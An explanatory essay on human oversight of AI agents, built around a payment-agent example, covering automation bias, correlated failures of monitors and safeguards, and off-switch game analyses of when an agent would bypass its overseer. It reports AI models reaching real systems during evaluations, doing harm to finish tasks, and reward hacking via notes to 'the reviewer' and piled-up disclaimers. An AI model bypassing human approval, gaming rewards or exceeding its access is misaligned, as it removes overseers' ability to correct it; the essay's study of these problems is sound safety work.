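Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This makes it harder to learn how far to trust agents than search engines, but users may still adapt, as some people expect. Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the claim that better-trained models will need less oversight. They argue that users' ratings are an unreliable guide for such training, because people prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical.

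Organisations often plan for a more capable overseer than they have. EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions. Two are about the technology: that a system will stay within the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand over to a person when something unusual happens. Three are about the overseer: that she knows what to do, is able to do it and has the right intentions. The other seven concern how the two work together:

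- Automation leaves human judgement unaffected.
- A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it.
- The overseer has the authority to decide.
- People and machines work better in combination.
- The overseer has workable means of overriding the system.
- Explanations improve oversight.
- Oversight can make up for a poor system.

Several of these assumptions failed at once in Poland, where employment offices used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the formal power to override the software, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

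### Can better design fix oversight?

The Polish advisers might have done well under better conditions. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight fails easily, but they emphasise poorly designed arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. They also distinguish three increasingly demanding aims for an overseer: taking over when a system fails, catching its errors, and relying on it so selectively that the two together do better than either alone. The negative average in Vaccaro's analysis means that, on average, people working with AI did not achieve the third aim. Overseers might still catch enough errors to be worth having.

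It is easy to design oversight badly. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, experts had 20 minutes to check how an AI had marked 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops led to twelve suggestions for better interfaces but did not test whether those interfaces help people catch more errors.

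Researchers have tested some other changes, with mixed results.

| Change | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and confidence scores | No significant effect on average (Vaccaro and colleagues) | Tested, no clear benefit |
| Training and instructions to verify | Automation bias persists (Green) | Tested, not enough alone |
| Authority to refuse | Judges have it and often use it badly (Green) | Observed in practice, not enough alone |
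| Rules that users write in advance | Stopped less overreach than step-by-step approval (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*) | Tested, worse |
| Deciding before seeing the machine's advice | Can reduce over-reliance, though users may dislike it (Mitchell and colleagues) | Some tests, promising |
| Giving people and AI separate parts of a task | Small gain in three experiments, possibly due to chance (Vaccaro and colleagues) | Hardly tested |
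| More time for each review | Time pressure can worsen automation bias (EDPS) | Indirect evidence |
| Breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI | Recommended by Mitchell and colleagues | Proposed for agents |

Explanations can even make people's decisions worse. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. When the software recommended the wrong drug and gave a simple, readable explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. An explanation from the payment agent could mislead the clerk in the same way if it made the agent's mistake sound convincing. The order itself would be more useful to her, because she could compare it with the invoice.

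The evidence for independent judgement is stronger. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined medical professionals with AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because people and machines made different errors that tended to cancel out. A clerk who reads the agent's conclusion first may repeat its error, and that advantage may be lost. The firm could ask her to record her own view of a large payment before it shows her the agent's note. This might be feasible for four payments a day, but it would take too long for 400.

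The most popular proposal is to send people fewer requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that, in responses to the US government, Anthropic and the search company Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core weakness, and Microsoft argued for sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions. Google DeepMind also anticipates attacks that deliberately wear reviewers down. A fraudster could try this on the clerk by sending dozens of harmless but odd-looking invoices before the false one.

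The reasoning behind the proposal is sound. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that, when a reviewer tires, safety is greatest if she is asked about some actions rather than all of them. Suppose ten of the firm's payments are bad, and a filter flags eight of them as risky. If the clerk sees only the flagged payments and catches 90% of the bad ones among them, she stops about seven. If she sees every payment and catches 14% of the bad ones, as Anthropic's testers did, she stops one or two. The best share of payments to show her depends on how quickly she tires and how good the filter is, and the firm would have to measure both.

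Some ways of reducing approval requests can weaken oversight. In the experiment on permission policies, some participants wrote rules about what the agent could do, and the software asked them only about the remaining actions. In an initial sample of 94 people, this arrangement blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving each action. Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, so the true gap could be from 10 to 40 points, but the result was similar in a larger group of rule-writers. People seem to find it hard to predict which actions they would object to.

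Good design can therefore improve oversight, but a design that seems plausible may still fail. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers describe an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. They want the law to require tests of whether overseers succeed. The payment firm could run such a test by planting false invoices in the clerk's queue. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving overseers a break or retraining when they miss planted items, but warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to rate staff.

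### What people do besides catching errors

Suppose the agent rejects an invoice because it arrived two days after the contract's deadline, and the supplier appeals, explaining that a flood closed its office. The agent applied the rule correctly, but the clerk can still decide that enforcing the deadline would be unfair. How well she makes such decisions has little to do with how many false invoices she catches.

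Justice and fairness are reasons to involve people even where a machine makes fewer errors. Gaube and colleagues count judgements about both as part of oversight. *Better together*, an article on oversight under the EU's AI Act, connects human involvement with fairness in the sense of accountability and empathy, and notes that the EU's Court of Justice has linked fairness to human intervention in automated decisions.

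But people don't automatically perform these roles well. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment brought their own preferences to the task, and those interviewed put their employer's interests first. Appeals put the burden on people who have already been harmed. Green notes that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review, and that remedies can be slow. A human reviewer may also make a process look fairer than it is, for example to a supplier whose reviewer confirms every rejection. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains that people tend to trust the use of AI more when a human is involved, partly because they assume humans are better at considering individual circumstances.

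Green also warns that oversight rules can shift blame from the managers and vendors who designed a system to front-line staff with little power over it. He would instead require a government agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before starting. Under the same principle, the payment firm's finance director would have to show that the clerk can catch false invoices before relying on her approval as a safeguard. The director would be held responsible for the losses if the clerk had never had a realistic chance of preventing them.

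## How much protection does a second kind of measure add?

A clerk who misses many false invoices is still worth employing if she catches the ones that get past the payment limits. How much she adds depends on this formula:

chance that both measures fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails when the first has failed

The last term is easy to get wrong. A firm that knows how often its monitoring fails overall can use that figure if the two measures fail independently. But if they tend to fail on the same payments, the monitoring fails more often than usual on the payments that the limits let through. In the extreme case, it misses all of them and adds no protection.

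Defence in depth means using several protections so that safety survives the failure of some. Nuclear plants, for example, have surveillance and emergency procedures as well as reliable equipment. The psychologist James Reason pictured such protections as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening only when the holes in all the slices line up. In terms of the formula, a hole in the back slice matters only where it lies behind a hole in the front one.

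Dung and Mai show how much the added protection depends on whether safety techniques fail independently. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in 10 billion cases if their failures were independent. If they always failed in the same cases, all ten would fail 10% of the time, and a single technique with a 1% failure rate would be safer.

A measure also has to cover the error in question. The payment firm's $5,000 cap can't stop a false invoice for $4,800, so it adds no protection against that fraud. A firm that counts its safeguards without checking which errors each one covers will overestimate its protection.

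### Working through the payment agent's errors

Suppose 100 of the agent's 100,000 payments a year would be seriously wrong if nothing stopped them. The design limits stop 90%, so ten get through. The filter and the clerk together miss 20% of what reaches them, which is roughly what happens if the filter flags 90% of bad payments and the clerk rejects 90% of those. If the failures are independent, the number of errors that remain is

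100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2

Now suppose a fraudster has got his bank account onto the firm's supplier list. The payee limit lets his invoices through. So does the filter, because it checks accounts against the same list, and the clerk sees nothing unusual. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or mistaken assumption defeats two safeguards at once. If half of the errors that pass the limits also pass the monitoring for a shared reason like this, and the monitoring misses 20% of the other half, the result is

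100 × 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 6

The table shows what the firm could gain by changing its monitoring.

| Monitoring | Errors left per year |
|---|---|
| Misses 20%, with no shared cause | 2 |
| Half of the errors share a cause, and it misses 20% of the rest | 6 |
| The same, but it misses only 10% of the rest | 5.5 |
| The same as the 6-error case, but only a quarter share a cause | 4 |
| The same as the 6-error case, plus another monitor with the same weakness | 5.2 |
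| A different monitor that misses 40% but shares no cause with the limits | 4 |

Monitoring is still worth having despite the shared cause, because it stops four of the ten errors. But making the monitor more accurate on ordinary errors can never bring the total below five. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed set of guardrails for generative AI, derives the same limit for any number of layers: extra layers cannot guarantee a joint failure rate below the part that comes from a common cause. To have at most three errors a year with the same 20% miss rate, the firm would have to reduce the shared part from a half to an eighth.

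The last row shows that a less accurate monitor can be the better choice. Dung and Mai similarly argue that researchers should often prefer a safety technique with a higher failure rate if it fails in different conditions from the others.

The firm could easily overlook this problem if it tested the monitoring on its own. In a test on all 100 bad payments, including the 90 that the limits would stop, the monitoring would miss 18 of those 90 and six of the other ten. The measured miss rate would be 24%, but the monitoring misses 60% of the bad payments that get past the limits.

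### How engineers estimate shared failures

The figure of one half is invented, but engineers in older industries estimate the equivalent figure from records of equipment failures. Their simplest measure is the beta factor, the share of a component's failures in which a common cause also disables its backup. The payment firm's beta factor is 50%. Suppose each of two pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If their failures were independent, both would fail once in a million attempts. With a beta factor of 5%, both fail about once in 20,000 attempts, 50 times as often.

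*Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes how analysts produce such estimates for American nuclear plants. The analysts read failure reports and decide whether several components failed for a shared reason. They grade unclear cases by how badly each component had degraded, how close together the failures came and how likely a shared cause is. Two analysts check each classification, and other experts review the results. The analysts then adjust the data so that, for example, they can use failures in a group of four pumps to help estimate the figure for a pair.

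For 1997 to 2015, the records contained 268 common-cause events and about 7,493 independent failures. After the adjustments, about 2% of failure events in pairs of components disabled both. The estimate from 1980 to 1995 was 4.7%. Common-cause events became less frequent, but the analysts also changed their method, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the classification still depends on engineering judgement.

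These figures are hard to apply to AI. A type of pump may stay in service for decades, but a vendor can replace a model within months, before anyone has seen enough failures to estimate similar figures for it. Engineers already lack this kind of data for ordinary software. Unlike pumps, AI systems also face people who try to exploit their weaknesses. A fraudster who finds an invoice that gets past both the limits and the monitoring will send more like it, so a shared weakness that accounted for few errors last year could account for most of them this year.

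### Experiments on programs and monitors

When long records aren't available, researchers can give several systems the same cases and count how often they fail together. In 1986 Knight and Leveson gave 27 programmers the same specification for software that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and each programmer wrote a version independently. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

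Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed on the same test in 429 of a million random tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The payment firm could have this problem if its policy said to pay "on delivery" without mentioning part deliveries. The agent, the filter and the clerk might all take that to mean paying in full when only half the order has arrived.

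Redundancy still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 to 131, when three programs voted on each answer. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) found that groups of three or five AI-written programs achieved 43% to 44% of the reliability gain they would have had if the programs failed independently. The figure fell below 30% when a single model had written every program in the group.

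In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested safeguards for agents more directly, using 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. A program compared each action with 174 fixed text patterns, and four AI models separately judged whether to allow it. The patterns resemble the firm's payee list, because people wrote them in advance and they apply equally to every action. The table compares two typical pairs.

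| Pair | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers. For two measures with the same miss rate, this is the logarithm of their joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of the miss rate of either one alone. The two judges in the table come to about 1.3 layers, so the second added about a third of an independent layer. Pairs of rules and a judge came to between 1.8 and 2.1. Pairs of judges from different vendors were hardly better than pairs from the same vendor; a judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek came to about 1.3.

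Improving one safeguard may also add no protection overall. When Yang gave the program extra rules for cloud computing, the number of dangerous actions it missed fell by a fifth. But every combination of three AI judges had already caught all the actions that the program newly detected.

Some cases may be harder for every safeguard, which makes safeguards fail together even when they have no fault in common. Suppose two checkers each miss 2% of easy false invoices and 38% of hard ones, and half of the false invoices are hard. Each checker misses 20% overall. If their misses were independent overall, both would miss 4% of the invoices. With no fault in common, they both miss 14.4% of the hard invoices and almost none of the easy ones, or 7.2% overall. Yang could not determine how much of the overlap between AI judges came from difficulty, with estimates ranging from 32% to 62% depending on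 how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses.

The result for rules and judges is encouraging but limited. Yang detected no correlation between them but could not establish independence, mostly because there were too few cases that both missed. The test also didn't include attackers adapting their methods to get past both. In a set of cases they hadn't been designed for, the rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions. A safeguard with that miss rate lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two are fully independent. On risky code collected by another team, the rules and judges overlapped considerably more.

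Yang also had to decide whether referring an action to a person counts as stopping it. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. It missed 1.4% if those referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. This choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. For the payment firm, the right way to count referrals depends on how often the clerk rejects what the filter sends her.

A firm may not know which version of a model it is using as a safeguard. In 50 of 112 batches, the provider answered Yang's requests to one AI judge with a different version of the model, and in 36 of those the change was visible only in the log of which model had replied. A firm's measurement of how much its safeguards overlap may therefore be out of date within months.

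### Training techniques that fail for the same reasons

Nobody can yet run such experiments for the failures that worry alignment researchers most, because those failures involve systems more capable than today's. Dung and Mai therefore rely on argument. They used the research literature to judge whether each of seven conditions could defeat each of seven techniques for training or designing safe AI.

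Two of the techniques are training on human feedback and training on AI feedback. A third, weak-to-strong generalisation, uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that AI systems can do, then trains the systems on the combined result. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own.

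| Condition that may defeat a technique | Techniques affected, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | 6 |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | 4, and 1 unclear |
| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | 4 |
| Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour spreads to others | 4 |
| Checking a task is not much easier than doing it | 4 |
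| AI systems collude with each other | 3, and 1 unclear |
| Developers won't accept the cost of the technique | 2, and 1 unclear |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are the three techniques that are easiest to add to current models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. A developer that uses all three gets much less protection than one would expect from three techniques. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both. But Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general-purpose system trained with debate, and it is not yet known whether the two techniques can be combined.

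These counts are based on theoretical judgements, which Dung and Mai call highly exploratory. They show whether a condition could defeat a technique, but not how likely the condition is or how often the technique would then fail. Two techniques can be vulnerable to the same condition and still fail in different cases. Some of the judgements are also unsettled. For instance, Dung and Mai warn of deception and collusion when discussing iterated amplification, but mark it as safe from both in their table.

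The analysis also leaves out monitoring, so it can't show how often safety training and monitoring would fail together. Dung and Mai consider monitoring a promising extra layer because it works so differently from training. Yet at least one of their conditions could affect both. If a clerk can't tell a false invoice from a real one, her ratings will train the agent badly, and she will then approve the bad payments it proposes.

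### Making two measures more independent

McDermid and colleagues recommend looking for shared causes both in a system and in how people developed it. For the payment firm, that means asking what information each measure uses, how it works, who built it and what assumptions it depends on.

A good first step is to give the monitor its own source of information, because a monitor that relies on an agent's account can inherit the agent's mistakes. In several incidents, Anthropic's models reached real systems during tests. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed one of these incidents, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude wrongly that the setting was simulated. The payment firm could reduce this risk by having its monitor compare each invoice with the warehouse's delivery record before reading the agent's note. The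 record doesn't come from the agent or the supplier, so a convincing invoice can't change it.

Changing the mechanism seems to help more than changing the vendor. Yang's fixed rules and AI judges overlapped much less than two AI judges did, even judges from different companies. To check a new bank account, the firm could also phone the supplier on a number it already had. The caller may be worse than software at spotting a forged invoice, but the quality of the forgery doesn't affect whether the real supplier confirms the account.

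Using different builders is still worthwhile, though it may help less than buyers expect. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, and that an agent and its monitor may share weaknesses if developers adapted both from the same underlying model. Nogueira and colleagues found more benefit from combining programs written by different models than from combining programs written by the same model, while Yang found little advantage in using AI judges from different vendors. The different tasks may explain the different results. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, so buying from another vendor may help less in future.

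Measures that otherwise have nothing in common can fail together if they rely on the same assumption. The payee limit, the filter and the clerk all depend on the supplier list being correct, so one false entry gets past all of them. The firm could have one employee propose changes to the list and another confirm them with the supplier. It could also have the auditor compare the list with signed contracts, which would expose a false entry even if both employees had missed it.

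The firm can test whether such changes work by planting false invoices designed to pass its limits. If it plants 50, monitoring with a 20% miss rate should let through about ten, and monitoring with the 60% rate from the calculation about 30, a difference large enough to see in a single test. Seeing it in real errors would take much longer, because only about ten a year reach the monitoring and the firm may never discover some of the errors that monitoring misses. But planted invoices can test only the shared weaknesses that somebody has thought of, and the person who designs them may make the same assumptions as the people who built the safeguards. The firm would learn more by having an outsider who hasn't seen how the filter works design the invoices.

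## Does each kind need the other, and can one weaken the other?

The limits and the monitoring affect each other, so counting the errors that each measure stops does not show what would happen if the firm changed one of them. The clerk can hold a payment only because an engineer built the hold, and the firm may allow larger payments because it knows she is monitoring them.

The case for combining the two kinds of measure rests on three claims: good design makes intervention possible, intervention deals with problems the designers did not foresee, and what people learn by intervening improves the next design. Each claim is true only under certain conditions.

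### Intervention needs a design that allows it

In 1893 the US Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes, so that a train's engineer "can control its speed". Perez (2026) cites this law in *The Law of Stop* to argue that stopping a machine takes both legal and technical preparation.

The payment firm's clerk depends on similar preparation. She can find a bad payment if there is a record of what the agent did, stop it if there is a pause before the money leaves, and undo it if the bank can recall the transfer. The agent must also accept being stopped, and it should be able to tell her request from a fraudster's. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets an agent check the operator's digital signature before it decides whether to stop.

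Design also determines how precisely people can intervene. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

Perez also had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. This probably overstates the problem, because incident lists tend to leave out harm that somebody prevented in time. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, people mostly lacked the technical means in incidents involving agents or physical harm, and the legal or institutional authority in those involving economic, societal or informational harm.

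A stop button doesn't guarantee that anyone will press it. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station in Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later.

### The off-switch game

An agent that can act on its surroundings may be able to get around its stop button. It might have a reason to, because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out, an agent can't achieve its goal if it is switched off.

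*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent would leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot can act at once and bypass the person in charge, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is good for her, but it isn't certain what that is.

Suppose the payment agent believes a payment has an 80% chance of being good, which would be worth 10 to the firm, and a 20% chance of being bad, which would cost 30. Switching off is worth 0. The other two options are worth:

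acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2

waiting for a clerk who never errs: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is better because the clerk stops only the bad payments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

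Now suppose the clerk decides wrongly with chance *e*, whether the payment is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.2 × *e* × (−30) = 8 − 14*e*

Waiting is worth more than 2 only while *e* is below 3/7, or about 43%. If she is wrong half the time, waiting is worth 1, and the agent does better by bypassing her.

The result also depends on how sure the agent is. The table keeps the same gains and losses and changes only the agent's confidence.

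| Agent's confidence that the payment is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect clerk | Waiting is better if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 43% |
| 90% | 6 | 9 | 25% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 2.9% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

A clerk who errs 10% of the time can stop the agents in the first two rows, but she can't stop those in the last two if they can get around her. Her skill and her button are the same in every row, so whether the button is useful depends on how the engineers built the agent. This proves that intervention needs design, at least for agents that choose whatever they expect to be best.

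Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also study a more realistic person, who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the agent's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve, its incentive to wait is

*σ*² × *r* − |*μ*| × *c*

Here *σ*² measures the agent's uncertainty, *r* measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's true value, *μ* is the value the agent expects, and *c* is the chance that the person overrules the agent. If she switched the agent off at random, *r* would be zero and the agent would gain nothing by waiting.

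On this account, corrigibility follows from the agent's uncertainty about what people want and its belief that their decisions are informative, without a separate rule to obey. Either condition can be missing for good reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool and think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

Designers can't solve the problem by making an agent as uncertain as possible, because it could no longer identify which actions were worth proposing. In simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

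### When the agent is wrongly certain or knows more than the clerk

An agent may be certain because somebody made a mistake. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows that an agent can lose its incentive to follow shutdown commands when programmers make errors in specifying the possible goals. For example, if the payment agent's programmers left out the possibility that paying a listed supplier is bad, the agent would treat the clerk's rejection as her mistake. Carey would prefer obedience to depend on fewer things going right, such as one small verified module working correctly. The firm could do this by running the stop in ordinary software that the agent can't change.

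Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a little human error can stop a confident agent from deferring. In one example, an assistant named Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice first is worth 40.5. Her answer could mislead Rob if he mishears her or if she is wrong about what she wants. If that happens more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking.

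Neth concludes that if people's signals can mislead the agent, designers have to give it the right starting beliefs. That may be just as hard as specifying exactly the right goal, which uncertainty about human wishes was supposed to make unnecessary. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are imperfectly rational, uncertainty is necessary for an agent to leave its switch alone. This is compatible with Neth's example, which shows that uncertainty is not always sufficient.

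Learning can also remove the uncertainty. The LessWrong forum's page on *updated deference* considers an agent that defers because people know something about its ideal goal that it doesn't. The agent may find it even better to learn the goal by watching them, and once it has learned all it can, it has no more reason to defer. In the table, it would move from the 80% row towards the 99% row. That might be harmless if it had learned the right goal, but if it had learned the wrong one, people could no longer correct it when they most needed to.

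The original game assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, an assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code works on. All four combinations are equally likely.

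| Computer | Result of running code for 1.0 | Result of running code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The two do better if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0, which averages (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant bypasses a perfectly rational user because it knows that code for version 1.0 will, at worst, fail harmlessly.

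The two share the same goal here, so the user benefits from not being asked. Requiring approval every time can therefore leave the user worse off, even with a well-meaning agent. Garber and colleagues also find that two obvious remedies, giving the person more information or the agent less, sometimes make the best policy less deferential. But if the person knows everything the agent knows, the agent can always defer to her without loss. The payment firm should therefore aim to show its clerk everything the agent has about a held payment, since a slightly better summary might not be enough.

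### An agent with no preference about when it stops

All these results concern idealised agents that maximise expected value, and Neth notes that nothing in the design of current models obviously corresponds to such a rule. In tests so far, models usually stop when someone tells them to, but none of the seven that Biyani and colleagues tested did so in every scenario.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a way to keep agents from resisting shutdown without relying on them to learn what people want. He expects developers to first train agents to do what people want, and then train them to dislike resisting shutdown. He offers his proposal as a "third line of defence" in case both fail. A dislike of resisting is hard to teach because what counts as resistance depends on what people want. For example, an agent is resisting if it avoids shutdown by manipulating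 its user, but not if it does so by satisfying her.

Thornley would train the agent to have preferences only between runs of the same length. It might prefer a five-hour run with 250 correct payments to one with 200. But it would have no preference between any five-hour run and any three-hour run, however good or bad either was. Thornley means that it would choose between them at random.

Ordinary indifference would be too fragile, because an agent that valued a short and a long run equally would start to prefer the long one as soon as it became slightly better, and might then resist being stopped. In Thornley's proposal, the agent doesn't come to prefer the longer run however much it improves. Together with some further conditions, this makes the agent act as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it was shut down. It would pursue its goals but use no resources to protect itself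 from the shutdown button. Thornley argues that this works even if the agent has a bad goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

To train such an agent, developers give it less reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length. Thornley reports that this works well in simple agents. The proposal covers only shutdown, not other parts of corrigibility such as letting people modify the agent.

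Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that Thornley's training can make an agent worse at its task. In a simple grid game, an agent collects coins and can press a button that extends the game from two moves to five. An ordinary agent presses it whenever the extra moves would bring more coins. An agent with Thornley's training presses it about half the time, even if the extra moves would bring thousands more coins. If the payment agent had to renew its session to finish the month's invoices, it might leave that to chance.

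Thorstad also doubts that this drawback is necessary. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop. It might then stop out of respect for the request, or because it takes the request as evidence that continuing would be dangerous. Thorstad argues that only an agent that badly misunderstood human wishes, or cared little about them, would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe, and that nobody has shown such an agent to be likely. Thornley's case is strongest if training can produce one. A developer who is unsure might accept the drawback for a very powerful agent but not for one that pays invoices under a spending cap.

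### What intervention adds, and what it teaches

The off-switch game also shows that human intervention can make up for what designers did not foresee if the human knows something the agent doesn't. Waiting for a perfect clerk adds 6 to the value of the first payment because she knows whether the payment is good, but waiting would add nothing if she knew no more than the agent.

The clerk can usually add something to the safeguards built in beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare an AI system's goal to a contract that can't provide for every event. The firm might approve a timber merchant in January and hear in June that criminals have taken over the merchant's email account. The payee list still permits the payment, but a clerk who has heard the news can stop it.

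However, monitoring may also miss what a system's designers fail to foresee. From April 2026 Anthropic worked to improve security across the company, and it continued to expand its monitoring of the agents it used internally. It later acknowledged that this work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, where its models went on to reach real systems. For most evaluations, it had only reviewed a sample of records afterwards. Intervention therefore deals much better with unforeseen actions than with actions in places the designers did not foresee.

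The same incidents are evidence that intervention improves the next design. The models' instructions said they had no internet access when they did, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real. Anthropic now asks evaluators to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. It also asks them to confirm that each task is solvable, since agents that can't complete a task often look for ways around it.

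Similar learning happens during training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training because of reward hacking. The model had written notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer, and had piled up disclaimers, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic then changed the training tasks to prevent a repeat.

But finding a fault doesn't guarantee that the next design will be free of it. Anthropic's preliminary investigation of the incidents found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that suited the task and were willing to do harm to finish it. The company had described both faults in its published assessments of earlier models.

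### Substitutes or complements?

Economists have studied a similar choice between safety rules, which apply before anyone is hurt, and liability, which makes whoever caused the harm pay afterwards. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell argued that liability works better when the people creating a risk understand it better than a regulator does. It also tends to be cheaper to administer, because courts deal only with cases where harm has occurred. Rules work better when the people creating the risk couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause or would probably escape a lawsuit.

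The payment agent's vendor knows more than any regulator about why the agent misreads credit notes, so the prospect of paying for the errors should encourage the vendor to fix them. That incentive is weak if nobody can trace a loss to the vendor, or if one large loss would bankrupt it. Liability works by influencing people before the harm happens. It can make a vendor more careful but not the agent, so the comparison with AI applies only to the people and firms behind a system.

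Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson argue in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation: Substitutes or Complements?* (1990) that liability alone can lead firms to take too little or too much care, because they often can't predict how much a court will demand. A minimum safety standard can raise care where it is too low. Since liability still encourages some care, the standard can be lower than it would need to be on its own. The two are complements because the standard corrects a weakness in liability, but they are also partial substitutes because having one reduces how much of the other is needed.

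The same is true of the payment firm's measures. Suppose its monitoring costs $50,000 a year and catches 80% of the bad payments that reach it, each of which would cost the firm $5,000. If the firm's limits let 50 bad payments through in a year, monitoring saves $200,000, well above its cost. If better limits let only ten through, it saves $40,000, which is less than it costs. Limits that prevent errors are thus a substitute for monitoring.

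The hold on payments has the opposite effect. It gives a clerk time to stop the payment when she spots a false invoice, so each additional one she catches saves up to $5,000. Without the hold, she may be too late to save the money, and making her more accurate gains the firm little. Records, pauses and reversible steps all make intervention more valuable, so the firm should improve them along with its monitoring. Whether the firm needs more monitoring after tightening its limits depends on how much the remaining errors could cost.

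### How one kind weakens the other

A human overseer with little influence can become an excuse for poor design. Manheim and Homewood warn that someone who merely approves a computer's decisions may provide only "a veneer of human oversight". Suppose ten false invoices a year get past the payment firm's limits, each for the maximum of $5,000, so the firm loses $50,000. It then hires a clerk, feels safer, and raises the cap to $50,000. If she catches half of the false invoices but fraudsters now bill up to the new cap, the firm loses $250,000 a year, five times as much as before it hired her.

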